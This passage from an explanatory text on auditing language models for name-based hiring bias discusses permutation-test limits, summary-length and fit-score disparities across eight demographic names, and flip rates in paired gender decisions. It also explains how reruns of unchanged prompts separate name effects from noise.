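With six résumés, the lowest possible p-value is 2/64 = 0.031, reached when all the differences have the same sign. Running each résumé a thousand times would not lower this limit. Where several pairs share a résumé, the auditor should average their differences before flipping signs, as Young and Matthews do with their patients. Otherwise the test treats repeated measurements of one résumé as independent evidence.

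A low p-value does not show that an effect is large. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of invented résumés, with each résumé shown under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. They extended the permutation test to eight names by shuffling the names among the summaries of each résumé. Average summary length differed significantly between groups, but by at most 0.71 tokens.

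### Large changes behind a small average

An average near zero can also hide large changes for some applicants. In the same study, the last sentence of each summary described how well the applicant suited the job. Two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, scored each applicant from 1 to 10 on that sentence alone, using the summaries Gemma had written. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, no group scored significantly higher than another, yet the highest and lowest of the eight scores were at least 2 points apart for 14% of applicants. With Gemma as the judge, they were that far apart for 21%. When the judges read the résumés instead, these figures fell to 5% and 8%, but some groups scored consistently higher than others.

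Eight noisy scores would differ even under one name, so names don't cause all of this spread. Nghiem and colleagues also compared how much the wording changed under a new name with how much it changed when they reran the same name. When a new name changed the wording unusually strongly, a rerun did too in 72% to 88% of cases. The name therefore seems to matter mostly where the model's assessment is already unstable. A company could find many of these unstable cases by rerunning applications unchanged, then send them to a person for review.

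The large correspondence audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* raises the same question for yes-or-no decisions. On race, its results ranged from a gap of 2.12 percentage points favouring White names for GPT-3.5-turbo to one of 3.01 points favouring Black names for Llama 3.1 8B. On gender, it compared 48,048 pairs of applications for each model.

| Model | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced | Pairs with different decisions | Gap (percentage points) |
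|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,873 | 1,886 | 7.8% | 0.03 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,738 | 1,684 | 7.1% | 0.11 for men |
| Gemma-4-31B | 499 | 586 | 2.3% | 0.18 for women |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,137 | 3,926 | 10.5% | 5.80 for women |

The gap depends only on the difference between the first two columns of numbers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, those two numbers are nearly equal, so the gap is close to zero and not significant, even though the model made different decisions in 3,759 pairs. Gemma-4-31B did so in far fewer pairs, but its gap is significant.

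The study did not rerun unchanged prompts, so it can't show whether Gemini's 7.8% flip rate comes from gender or from noise. Running each version once more would help to separate them. By the formula from Bellibatlu and colleagues, the flip rate minus the average rerun rate equals the average squared effect of gender, so effects in opposite directions don't cancel. If reruns also changed 7.8% of Gemini's decisions, there would be no sign that gender affected any applicant's outcome. If they changed only 5.8%, the average squared effect would be 0.02. Gender alone could then decide the outcome for 2% of applicants, or it could shift everyone's chances by about 14 percentage points, up for some and down for others.
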